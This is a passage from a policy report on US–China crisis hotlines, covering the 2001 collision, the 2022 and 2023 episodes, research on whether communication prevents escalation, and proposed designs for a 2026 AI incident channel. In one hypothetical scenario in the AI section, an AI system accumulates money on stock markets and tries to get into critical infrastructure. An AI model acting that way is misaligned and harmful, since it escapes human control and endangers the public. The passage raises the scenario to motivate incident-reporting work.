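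Except for the 2014 memoranda, these channels mostly work only if the other side agrees to talk, because a telephone call requires someone to answer. The Washington–Moscow Hotline carries text, so Kosygin could send his 1967 ultimatum without Johnson first agreeing to talk.

The leaders' line had its first serious test in May 1999. During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. But China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not take a call from President Bill Clinton until 14 May, a week after the bombing. An earlier call would probably not have convinced him, since the Chinese government also rejected the detailed explanation an American envoy brought in June.

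### The collision of April 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 nautical miles from Hainan, an island province in southern China. The fighter pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan without permission, and Chinese forces detained its crew of 24.

| Chinese time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April, shortly after 9 a.m. | The aircraft collide |
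| 1 April, evening | An assistant foreign minister meets the American ambassador |
| 3 April, late evening | American officials see the crew for the first time |
| 11 April | The ambassador delivers a letter of regret |
| 12 April | The crew leaves Hainan |

The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. Even so, he and his staff spent about 12 hours trying to find someone in Beijing who would discuss the collision. The MMCA provided for meetings but had no emergency procedure. Bush and Jiang are not known to have used the leaders' line.

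The collision took seconds, so a faster line could not have prevented it. Beijing already knew of the danger, because American diplomats had protested in December 2000 about Chinese fighters flying too close. The 12 hours of silence were less than 5 per cent of the crew's 11 days in detention. The two governments spent most of the remaining time arguing over who was to blame and whether the United States would apologise. In the letter that ended the dispute, Washington said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without clearance, but did not accept blame for the collision.

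The silence may still have made the dispute harder to settle. Within about a day, each government had publicly blamed the other's pilot, which made it hard for either to back down. An early private conversation might have led to milder statements, but Chinese leaders depended on their own armed forces for an account of the collision, so they might have made the same accusations anyway.

### The suspension of August 2022

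Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022 despite Chinese warnings. Beijing claims the island and objects to official contacts with it. On 4 August Chinese forces fired ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan. On 5 August Beijing cancelled a planned conversation between regional military commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. American officials said Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, had also tried to call their Chinese counterparts that week without success.

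According to American officials, the cancelled contacts were scheduled talks, and some emergency contacts remained available. The two defence ministers met in Cambodia that November. But for more than a year, the cancellation left officers without the regular meetings where they could have discussed close encounters.

During the exercises, public announcements conveyed some of the information a private line could have carried. China had published the coordinates of its firing zones on 2 August, so American commanders knew which areas to avoid. On 4 August the White House announced that it was postponing a test of an intercontinental missile, a visible act that was easier to believe than a promise of restraint. The exercises ended without a clash between American and Chinese forces, but the calls might still have helped.

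### The balloon of February 2023

On 28 January 2023, a Chinese high-altitude balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. It crossed Canada and then drifted over the continental United States, where people saw it from the ground. On 3 February, China said it was a civilian weather research airship blown off course. The United States called it a surveillance balloon, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina at 2:39 p.m. Washington time on 4 February.

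The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. Its defence ministry said on 9 February that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The refusal could not have affected the decision to shoot, because Austin asked to talk only afterwards. Diplomats from the two countries also stayed in contact throughout. Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised the balloon with Chinese officials on 1 February and met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich on 18 February.

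An earlier message from Beijing might have mattered more than the call Austin wanted. American officials later thought the wind had probably blown the balloon off its planned route, and the Pentagon assessed that it had not collected intelligence over the United States. China's explanation may therefore have been partly true, but Beijing gave it six days after the balloon reached Alaska and also claimed the balloon was for weather research, which was hard to believe given its equipment. If Beijing had admitted on the first day that it had lost control of the balloon, Washington would have had more reason to treat the flight as an accident, though many Americans would still have wanted it shot down.

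### Why Beijing did not answer

American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near America's. Chinese critics of crisis channels argue that if a good line makes each encounter safer, Washington has less reason to stop. American officials say they have heard the channels compared to seat belts, which supposedly encourage people to drive too fast. In June 2023, after a Chinese destroyer crossed in front of an American one, Beijing accused the United States of "provoking risk" by sending vessels near China's coast, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025).

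A second Chinese argument is that military contact should follow political trust. In October 2026 a spokesman for China's defence ministry called diplomacy between the two presidents the "anchor" of the relationship and said it guided ties between the armed forces. American supporters of crisis channels, by contrast, want the lines mainly for times when trust has broken down.

American accounts usually attribute China's failure to answer to centralised authority or bargaining. On the first view, Chinese officers cannot speak until the party leadership has settled on a position. On the second, Beijing knows that Washington values contact, so it withholds it to punish Washington or extract concessions. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the White House, said in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. Carnegie Endowment (2021) quotes him urging Chinese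 leaders to "rethink their previous ambivalence" about crisis management.

Centralised authority explains China's silence better after the 2001 collision than in the later cases. The collision happened on a Sunday and surprised both governments, and Chinese officials had strong reasons to say nothing before their leaders had agreed on an account. In the later cases, people with the authority to talk decided not to. Beijing published a list of the contacts it was ending in 2022, and in 2023 it refused a specific request and gave a reason.

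Disagreement about rank has also got in the way. The Chinese defence minister does not command the forces, so in 2021 Austin asked to speak to Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that does. The request offended the defence ministry, according to CCAS's *CHINA-US*, which summarises a report in the *South China Morning Post*. A Chinese military source said that Austin's proper counterpart under protocol was Wei, the defence minister.

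The joint staff dialogue avoids some of this difficulty by connecting officers with similar jobs. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American officer, and his Chinese counterpart, General Fang Fenghui, signed the agreement in Beijing. American officials hoped it would "reduce the risk of miscalculation". Two calls between their successors, General Mark Milley and General Li Zuocheng, are the clearest example of conversations that may have done so. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an attack by the United States. Milley called Li on 30 October, and again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol, to assure him that no attack was coming.

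Li took both calls, so Chinese officers can answer when their leaders want them to. Milley had evidence of a specific misperception and could contradict it directly, which makes the calls a much better test of the theory than the balloon incident. But an American general planning an attack would have said the same thing, although Li could compare Milley's words with what American forces were doing. No Chinese record shows whether Li believed him or whether Beijing had been considering military action.

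The seat-belt argument fits the balloon incident least well, since the intruding craft was Chinese. The 2022 suspension did not make the United States withdraw either. Two American cruisers sailed through the Taiwan Strait on 28 August, and surveillance flights continued. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. Beijing could reply that the Americans would have operated even more freely with better lines. The intercept figures depend on the Pentagon's own definition of risk. They also fit a harsher version of the argument, that if Chinese leaders want American crews to feel in danger, they have good reason to refuse a channel meant to reassure those crews.

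China may have left calls unanswered as a bargaining tactic or because it lacked trust. Either could lead to silence when relations are bad, so the 2022 and 2023 cases cannot easily show which explanation is right. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, restricted military exchanges after the 2001 collision, and China suspended them in 2008 and 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Both governments seem to treat routine military contact partly as a favor they can withdraw.

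Some Chinese specialists disagree with the official line. CSIS's *Don't Blink* cites one, Zhang Tuosheng, who argues that the lack of crisis-management frameworks increases the risk of military conflict. It also cites Michael Swaine, an American specialist, who notes that scholars and former officials from the two countries have agreed on many possible mechanisms in unofficial talks, but governments have put few into practice.

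Habitual silence also makes a channel less informative. Suppose Beijing leaves nine calls in ten unanswered, whether or not it intends to attack. A president who put the chance of hostile intent at 40 percent before calling should still put it at 40 percent after hearing nothing. This is safer than being alarmed by every unanswered call, but the president has to rely on other evidence.

### Would an incidents-at-sea agreement help?

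The two navies could also try to rely less on calls to Beijing by adopting an agreement like INCSEA, as some American writers have proposed. Pedrozo opposed one in 2012, partly because he thought the Chinese navy lacked global reach and would gain prestige from equal treatment. He feared this prestige would help it win a larger share of China's defence budget, of which it already received more than a third in 2010.

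His point about reach is out of date, since China now has three aircraft carriers, a base in Djibouti and more warships than any other country. The prestige he objected to may also be useful, as it apparently helped keep the Soviet navy committed to INCSEA.

The legal objection is stronger. The United States rejects China's claim that it may restrict foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Pedrozo calls the two countries' readings of the law of the sea irreconcilable. The EP-3 was flying over China's zone, in airspace that Washington regards as international. The dispute concerns many of the waters where American and Chinese forces meet, whereas Washington's dispute with Moscow over innocent passage concerned coastal waters outside INCSEA's scope.

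Pedrozo also pointed out that most Chinese harassment of American ships came from law-enforcement vessels and civilian boats. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, south of Hainan. One was a navy intelligence ship, two were government patrol vessels and two were trawlers. An agreement between navies would have covered only one of the five. China also trains and directs a maritime militia of fishing crews and other civilians, whose boats are harder to identify than warships.

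The 2014 memorandum on encounters contains many of the rules that an INCSEA with China would include, but it covers only military ships and aircraft and is not legally binding. In 2015 the US and Chinese coast guards said they would seek an equivalent arrangement, but they have not announced one. The Chinese coast guard has reported to the Central Military Commission since 2018, so Beijing could no longer plausibly say that the coast guard is outside the military chain of command. The militia would be harder to include, because China would have to acknowledge which boats belong to the militia.

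Even a wider agreement on rules between American and Chinese crews would not cover some of the most dangerous encounters. On 11 August 2025, a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship while both were pursuing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Such incidents could draw in the United States because the Philippines is its treaty ally.

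### Resumption and the unsigned memorandum

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to resume high-level military communication. American officials said risky intercepts fell sharply after the agreement, before most of the talks had restarted, which suggests that a political decision had more effect than the channels themselves. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in April 2024 (Robertson 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). Dong declined to meet him that November, which Robertson (2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*) called the first such breakdown in a year. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

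Under President Donald Trump the contacts first shrank and then expanded. In November 2025 his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced after meeting Dong in Malaysia that the two sides would establish military channels, according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. The Chinese account of the meeting, quoted by Space War, focused more on the relationship, with Dong calling for policy-level dialogue "to enhance trust and dispel uncertainty". A month later the Americans were still asking for a wider range of contacts, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that by July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, was calling communication "stronger than it has been in years", though he was praising his own department's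 work.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also agreed on the channel for AI incidents. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders (Associated Press, carried by ABC News).

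Officials from the two militaries met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication, including additional channels and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Americans describe this working group as annual, but it first met in October 2020 and the Chinese defence ministry counted this meeting as its fourth. The MMCA has recovered more fully. Its session in Shanghai on 18–20 November was both the annual working-group meeting and the second of the year, and officers reviewed how the 2014 rules had worked, China Military Online reported. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) quoted a Chinese military expert who said that regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation, which is close to the American argument for such talks.

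Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that negotiators had hoped to finish the military memorandum before that meeting. Neither government had announced a signing by 5 December, and neither has published a draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether the memorandum would require anyone to answer a call. The *Post*'s sources attributed the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration, so Beijing may not have caused the delay this time.

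## Evidence from experiments, archives and ceasefire statistics

Psychologists can run the same dispute many times, letting some players talk and others not, and political scientists can compare thousands of diplomatic documents or dozens of ceasefires. Their results do not depend on the outcome of a single crisis, such as the 2023 balloon incident, where no one can know what would have happened if the Chinese defence minister had taken the American call. Most of the results, however, come from situations quite unlike a nuclear confrontation.

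### The trucking game

In 1960 Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss, psychologists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published an experiment in which two players each ran an imaginary trucking company and made 20 trips across a map. A trip earned 60 cents, less one cent for every second it took. The shortest route for both players included a stretch wide enough for only one truck. They entered it from opposite ends, so if they met there, one had to reverse. Each player also had a private road, but it was so long that a trip on it lost at least 10 cents. The players did best by taking turns on the shortest route.

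In some versions, one or both players also controlled a gate that could block the other's truck from the short road, which gave them a way to threaten the other player.

| Who had a gate | Average joint result over 20 trips |
|---|---:|
| Neither player | gain of $2.03 |
| One player | loss of $4.06 |
| Both players | loss of $8.75 |

Sixteen pairs played each version. *The Face of Bargaining* gives the same ranking, with two-sided threats the worst and no threats the best. A player whose opponent had a gate lost less money, on average, if she had no gate herself.

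Those pairs could not talk. In *Studies of interpersonal bargaining*, Deutsch and Krauss (1962) gave players headsets and let them speak whenever they liked. This made no significant difference to earnings, and players who talked more did not earn more, according to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023). Many players said little even though the line was open. Requiring both players to speak on every trip helped pairs in which only one player had a gate, but not pairs in which both did. In a follow-up published in 1966, Deutsch and Krauss coached players to make proposals they would consider fair in the other player's place. Coaching helped even when both players had gates, and conversation helped more after a deadlock than before one.

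Players could talk instantly over headsets, so the game is a fairly clean test of whether quick contact is enough to settle a dispute between people who can hurt each other. It was not enough. But no player had an accident to explain or made a harmless move that looked like an attack, so the game tests bargaining and provides little evidence about correcting misperceptions.

Later experiments were more favorable to communication. The money in the trucking game was imaginary, and in 1966 the psychologist Philip Gallo found that players cooperated far more when it was real. In 2010 Daniel Balliet combined the results of dozens of experiments with social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do so. Communication raised cooperation considerably, and the effect was larger when people talked face to face than when they wrote. Dustin Tingley and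 Barbara Walter (2011) studied threats that cost nothing to send, in a game where one player defends a market and another decides whether to enter it. The threats deterred some rivals in the early rounds but also made the senders more willing to fight, which is a reason to worry about crisis lines that make threats easy to send.

### What British officials learned from private talk

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Trager recounts that Russia from then on expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Most theories of cheap talk imply that Russia should have learned nothing from the answer, because it was private and Germany gave up nothing by sending it. The episode fits Trager's model, in which a hostile statement is informative because it can provoke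 countermeasures.

Trager looked for evidence of such learning in the Confidential Print, the papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. His data cover British conclusions about Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia from 1855 to July 1914. *The Inference Dataset* (2017) explains that each entry pairs a conclusion about another power with the evidence the official gave for it. A conclusion drawn from two pieces of evidence counts as two entries, but an inference that officials repeated counts only once.

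Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, found that about half of the inferences came from diplomatic encounters and a much smaller share from military evidence, such as a rival's arms-building. The pattern was similar in and out of crises, so quiet years alone do not explain it. He also coded the demands, offers and assurances that the other European powers made between 1900 and 1914. As one of his models predicted, threats from a weaker adversary conveyed more, because it risked more by making them.

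This is hard to reconcile with the view that rivals learn only from costly signals. The reviewers in Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), *ISSF Roundtable XI-16*, admire the work but point out several limits. Anne Sartori notes that foreign office staff are more likely to write about what they hear through diplomatic channels. A war ministry's files might give armies and fleets a larger share. Todd Hall adds that signals nobody noticed left no trace in the documents, and that European diplomats of the period shared habits and expectations that later rivals may lack. The share of inferences drawn from diplomacy also does not measure how many of those inferences were correct.

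Trager's result is also difficult to apply to crisis channels because it concerns private *threats*. He argues that such a threat can be believable because the sender suffers if the rival believes it and prepares for war. A government that says its missile went astray, however, benefits from being believed whether or not it is telling the truth. Another of Trager's mechanisms may help a little. He argues that a state's approach to another can be credible when it leaves the state open to exploitation, and an admission of fault that invites demands for compensation or inspection would do that.

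Trager's model also includes wars that happen because a determined state hides its determination. A warning might make its rival give way, but it might instead lead the rival to prepare, so the state keeps quiet and hopes to catch the rival off guard. A faster channel would not help in these cases, because the state does not want to reveal its intentions.

### Words and actions in the Berlin crisis

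Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used American records to compare words with actions during the dispute over Berlin from 1958 to 1963. They collected more than 18,000 documents. State Department telegrams supplied private Soviet statements, a government monitoring service supplied public ones, and White House papers showed what American leaders thought. They also identified 91 hostile acts from *New York Times* reports, and 81 of these acts involved detaining or halting military convoys and transports. They hand-coded a sample of the documents for willingness to use force over Berlin, then trained a statistical model on that sample to classify the rest.

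Actions affected White House beliefs most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Neither kind of statement had much effect compared with actions, so the difference between them mattered little in practice. Still, if public commitments made leaders' words more credible, public statements should have had more effect than private ones. Katagiri and Min attribute the opposite result to noise in the public statements. The monitoring service recorded over 10,700 Soviet items about Berlin in those years, aimed at many audiences, whereas a private message had one addressee and usually one point.

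Attention was also limited in the White House. Only 13 of the 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. The Pentagon reported that a Hotline message got the Soviet leader's immediate attention, and this may matter more than saving a few hours in delivery.

These findings come from one crisis and one government's files, and a model that counts words can miss a veiled threat. Katagiri and Min's main historical illustration is also doubtful. Brezhnev's threat to act alone in the Middle East, which alarmed Washington, was in a private letter that Dobrynin delivered on 24 October 1973. Katagiri and Min write that Brezhnev made the threat publicly and that only private communication resolved the standoff. If he meant the letter as a plea for help, as Simon and Simon believe, then Washington misread him even though the message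 was private.

Officials in the same government who read a message may also disagree about what counts as evidence. A study presented at Harvard's Belfer Center found that American intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions by military capabilities, while decision-makers paid very little attention to those capabilities. A message that reassures a president could therefore fail to reassure the intelligence agencies.

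### Ceasefires and the return of war

Fortna, in *Peace Time* (2004), asked whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long peace lasts. She studied 48 ceasefires between pairs of states after 1945, using hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that war returns in a given period if peace has lasted until then. She measured an agreement's strength by features such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, guarantees by outside powers, joint commissions for settling disputes, and confidence-building measures, a category that covers both hotlines and steps such as giving notice of military exercises.

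Agreements differ in strength partly because some wars are harder to end for good than others, so simply comparing how often war returns after strong and weak agreements can mislead badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that war returns in 60 per cent of hard cases with a weak agreement and 40 per cent with a strong one, while in easy cases it returns in 10 per cent with a weak agreement and 5 per cent with a strong one. If 80 of every 100 strong agreements follow hard wars, but only 20 of every 100 weak ones do, war returns after 33 per cent of strong agreements and 20 per cent of weak ones. The strong agreements look worse even though they reduce the risk in both hard and easy cases.

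Fortna found that states usually put more effort into keeping the peace when it is harder to keep. She therefore controlled for factors that affect this difficulty, including how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and the two sides' relative strength. With these controls, strong agreements markedly lowered the risk of another war. She could not control for unrecorded factors, such as a private decision by both governments that they had had enough of fighting. Such a decision would make both a strong agreement and a lasting peace more likely, so some of the apparent effect may be due to it.

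The mechanisms Fortna highlights are demilitarised zones, commissions, peacekeeping and outside guarantees. Hotlines are not among them, but this does not show that hotlines fail. They were only one part of a broader category, and she measured whether full-scale war resumed, whereas a hotline might mostly help with smaller incidents.

### The missing hotline study

No published study seems to isolate the effect of a hotline on escalation or war. *Call me maybe*, an investigation by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, found a clear theory of how hotlines should help but "little empirical evidence" that they do.

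Parts of the necessary data exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2024) lists the lines between nuclear-armed states, though a study would also need lines between other states and, above all, comparable rivals with no line. The University of Tübingen's *CBM Dataset Manual* describes data on confidence-building measures between strategic rivals. For outcomes, Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, cover military confrontations from 1816 to 2014 and give minimum and maximum estimates of deaths. (This Miller is not the author of *Nuclear Hotlines*.)

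For every incident between two rivals, a researcher would then have to record whether a line existed and worked, whether anyone used it, when the message arrived, what other channels were open and what the receiver was about to do. Incidents in which nobody called matter just as much but are the least likely to leave a record.

Even complete data might not settle the question, because wars are rare. If a hotline halved the chance that a crisis became a war, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, a study would need about 900 crises with a hotline and 900 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Studying a more common outcome would require fewer cases. If a hotline cut the share of incidents that led to shooting from 40 to 20 per cent, about 80 incidents in each group would be enough.

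The effect of crisis lines is hard to isolate because governments choose when to build and use them. Technical breakdowns could help, since a severed cable has nothing to do with relations between the two leaders. Incidents during an outage would therefore make a fair comparison with incidents just before and after it. Political suspensions, like China's in 2022 or North Korea's repeated refusals to answer South Korean calls, are much less useful because the dispute behind the suspension can also cause the incidents.

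Crisis wargames could also separate the effect of a message's speed from that of its credibility, which is rarely possible with historical cases. Organisers can give only some teams a working line, delay messages by a random interval, or vary whether a message comes with evidence. However, players do not face real destruction and may answer calls that an actual government would ignore.

### Comparison with the historical cases

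The trucking game results fit the cases in which rivals had a line but made little use of it, such as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the calls that Beijing declined. They may also help explain INCSEA's better record, since its yearly reviews and agreed rules combined compulsory communication with something like coaching. The joint commissions Fortna studied are more like those reviews than like a hotline.

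In several of the crises, as in Berlin, rivals judged each other more by actions than by words. In July 1914 the Tsar's solemn promise counted for less than his army's preparations, and in March 2022 Pakistan apparently judged India's stray missile by its behaviour when India had offered no explanation.

The archival evidence and the historical cases differ most on the effect of private messages. The officials in Trager's archival study constantly learned from such messages, but few of the messages in the historical cases clearly changed a decision. One reason is that officials can revise their opinion of a rival without changing policy. The two sets of evidence also involve different kinds of message. Kosygin's ultimatum of June 1967 was a private threat, and it led the Americans to press Israel harder, much as Trager's theory would predict. Johnson's denial that American carriers had joined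 the Israeli attack, by contrast, needed confirmation from the Soviet ships that had been watching the carriers.

India and Pakistan made nearly the same promise about the Line of Control in 2018 and 2021. It failed the first time but held the second, after the two governments' priorities had changed. This is hard to reconcile with Fortna's emphasis on the content of agreements, and her statistics might miss the influence of changing priorities.

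None of these studies varied how long a message took to arrive, so the experimental and statistical evidence includes nothing comparable to the Tsar's brief cancellation of general mobilisation in 1914. That is the clearest historical case of a fast message changing a decision.

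## The US–China AI incident channel and the proposals behind it

The United States and China agreed to create their AI incident channel in September 2026, after more than two years of intermittent AI talks. Each government described it in one sentence when announcing it. Researchers have published much more detailed designs, which help show what the governments have not yet decided or disclosed.

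### Talks before the agreement, 2024–26

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes the meeting as a discussion of AI safety, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes it as focused on military uses.

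The governments had not resumed these talks two years later, according to Tech Policy Press. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) uses the stalled Geneva meeting to argue that each delegation needs both senior officials and real technical experts.

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control, so it is unclear whether an officer approving a launch on the advice of an AI warning system would count. They also created no way for one government to ask the other about a suspected breach.

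President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea of regular talks, but officials described the outcome in three ways. The Chinese foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned "guardrails". A protocol against proliferation would probably require both governments to impose rules on their own companies, whereas a dialogue requires only meetings. On 14 July, MacCarthy and Schonander still called the dialogue "proposed".

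### The September agreement

The incident channel came out of trade negotiations. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on the weekend of 19–20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit to Washington, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reported that Bessent then said they had discussed a plan for the two countries to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents. Bessent runs the US Treasury and He Lifeng oversees economic policy, so neither leads an agency that would normally detect or handle an AI incident.

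Xi's visit ended on Friday 25 September, apparently without a formal agreement on AI. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet that included one, and the Chinese government published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article reprinted by ChinaTechNews, quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
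| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government did not use the term in its own statement, and Xinhua announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence".

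So far this is only a difference in vocabulary, because American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But many researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. An official who understood it that way could decide that a malfunctioning drone or a stolen chatbot was not an "SI incident" and send no alert. Trump said in November that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

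Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither government is known to have answered these questions since, and neither has publicly named the office that will staff its end or promised to reply within a set time. It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. The two armed forces are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so diplomats may intend to leave weapons to the military, but no official has said so.

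### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent gave a few more details on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. That description suggests the channel would carry notifications more than conversations, and only for incidents above some threshold, which Bessent did not give.

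The channel does not seem to have existed yet. Phoenix News's *Bessent: US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks with China in Shenzhen* (2026), a Chinese report on the speech, described the channel as something Washington hoped to build with Beijing.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account appears in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. In it, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for cooperation in areas including "super intelligence". The account does not mention the incident channel or the dialogue, but such summaries often omit matters that officials discussed.

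The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, they have gone further than Biden and Xi, whose 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the agreement first to "any military decisions" and later to any "major military operation". A ship's defences that fired at an incoming missile without a human order might break the first version but probably not the second. The Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so Beijing may not accept either version.

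As of 5 December, neither government was known to have announced that the dialogue had held its November session or that the channel was working. They may have treated the Shenzhen summit as that session, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Three designs

Newspapers have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Ruhl's proposal is the closest to a red telephone of the detailed ones. He manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, the group that found little empirical evidence for the effects of hotlines. He suggests either creating a new line for AI incidents or explicitly agreeing to discuss them on existing lines. His proposal covers both civilian and military systems.

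Ruhl illustrates the need with two scenarios. In one, American autonomous weapons malfunction or lose contact with their swarm in the South China Sea, and the US armed forces want to tell China that whatever the weapons are doing is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system from a company in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to act together. A line would help them make contact faster, but they would still have to establish what the system was doing and agree on how to stop it.

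Ruhl also proposes an agreement modelled on the 1971 US–Soviet accord on nuclear accidents. It could require each government to announce large AI training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. When he wrote, an executive order required American companies to report their largest training runs to the US government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government would therefore need another way to learn about such runs before it could announce them.

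Godek and Elmgren, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, propose a standing dialogue in place of a single line. They modelled it on the MMCA, the two countries' military maritime talks. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups on military and civilian AI, whose members would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The subgroups would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write procedures for incident notifications and review incidents afterwards. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone.

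The reviews are promising, given how well yearly reviews served INCSEA. The MMCA is a mixed model, since Beijing cancelled its meetings in 2022. Godek and Elmgren argue that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The MMCA's recovery since 2023 partly supports this, but an AI incident could easily happen during a suspension of a year or more.

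After the May summit, Elmgren and Koh, also of IAPS, published provisional recommendations for a third design. Civilian agencies would use this channel to notify each other of urgent incidents. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. It also excludes attacks clearly attributed to a state, which they would leave to other channels.

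The State Department could run the American side of the channel with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with leading AI companies. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Elmgren and Koh compare their proposal with the NRRC in Washington, whose director comes from the State Department and whose deputy is a military officer. In their version, the deputy would come from CAISI.

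| | Ruhl | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Hotline and an agreement on incidents | Standing dialogue | Notification channel |
| Scope | Civilian and military AI | Civilian and military AI, in separate subgroups | Shared dangers such as theft, criminal misuse and loss of control |
| Operator | Not specified | Appointed representatives and lead agencies | Foreign ministries and civilian AI agencies |
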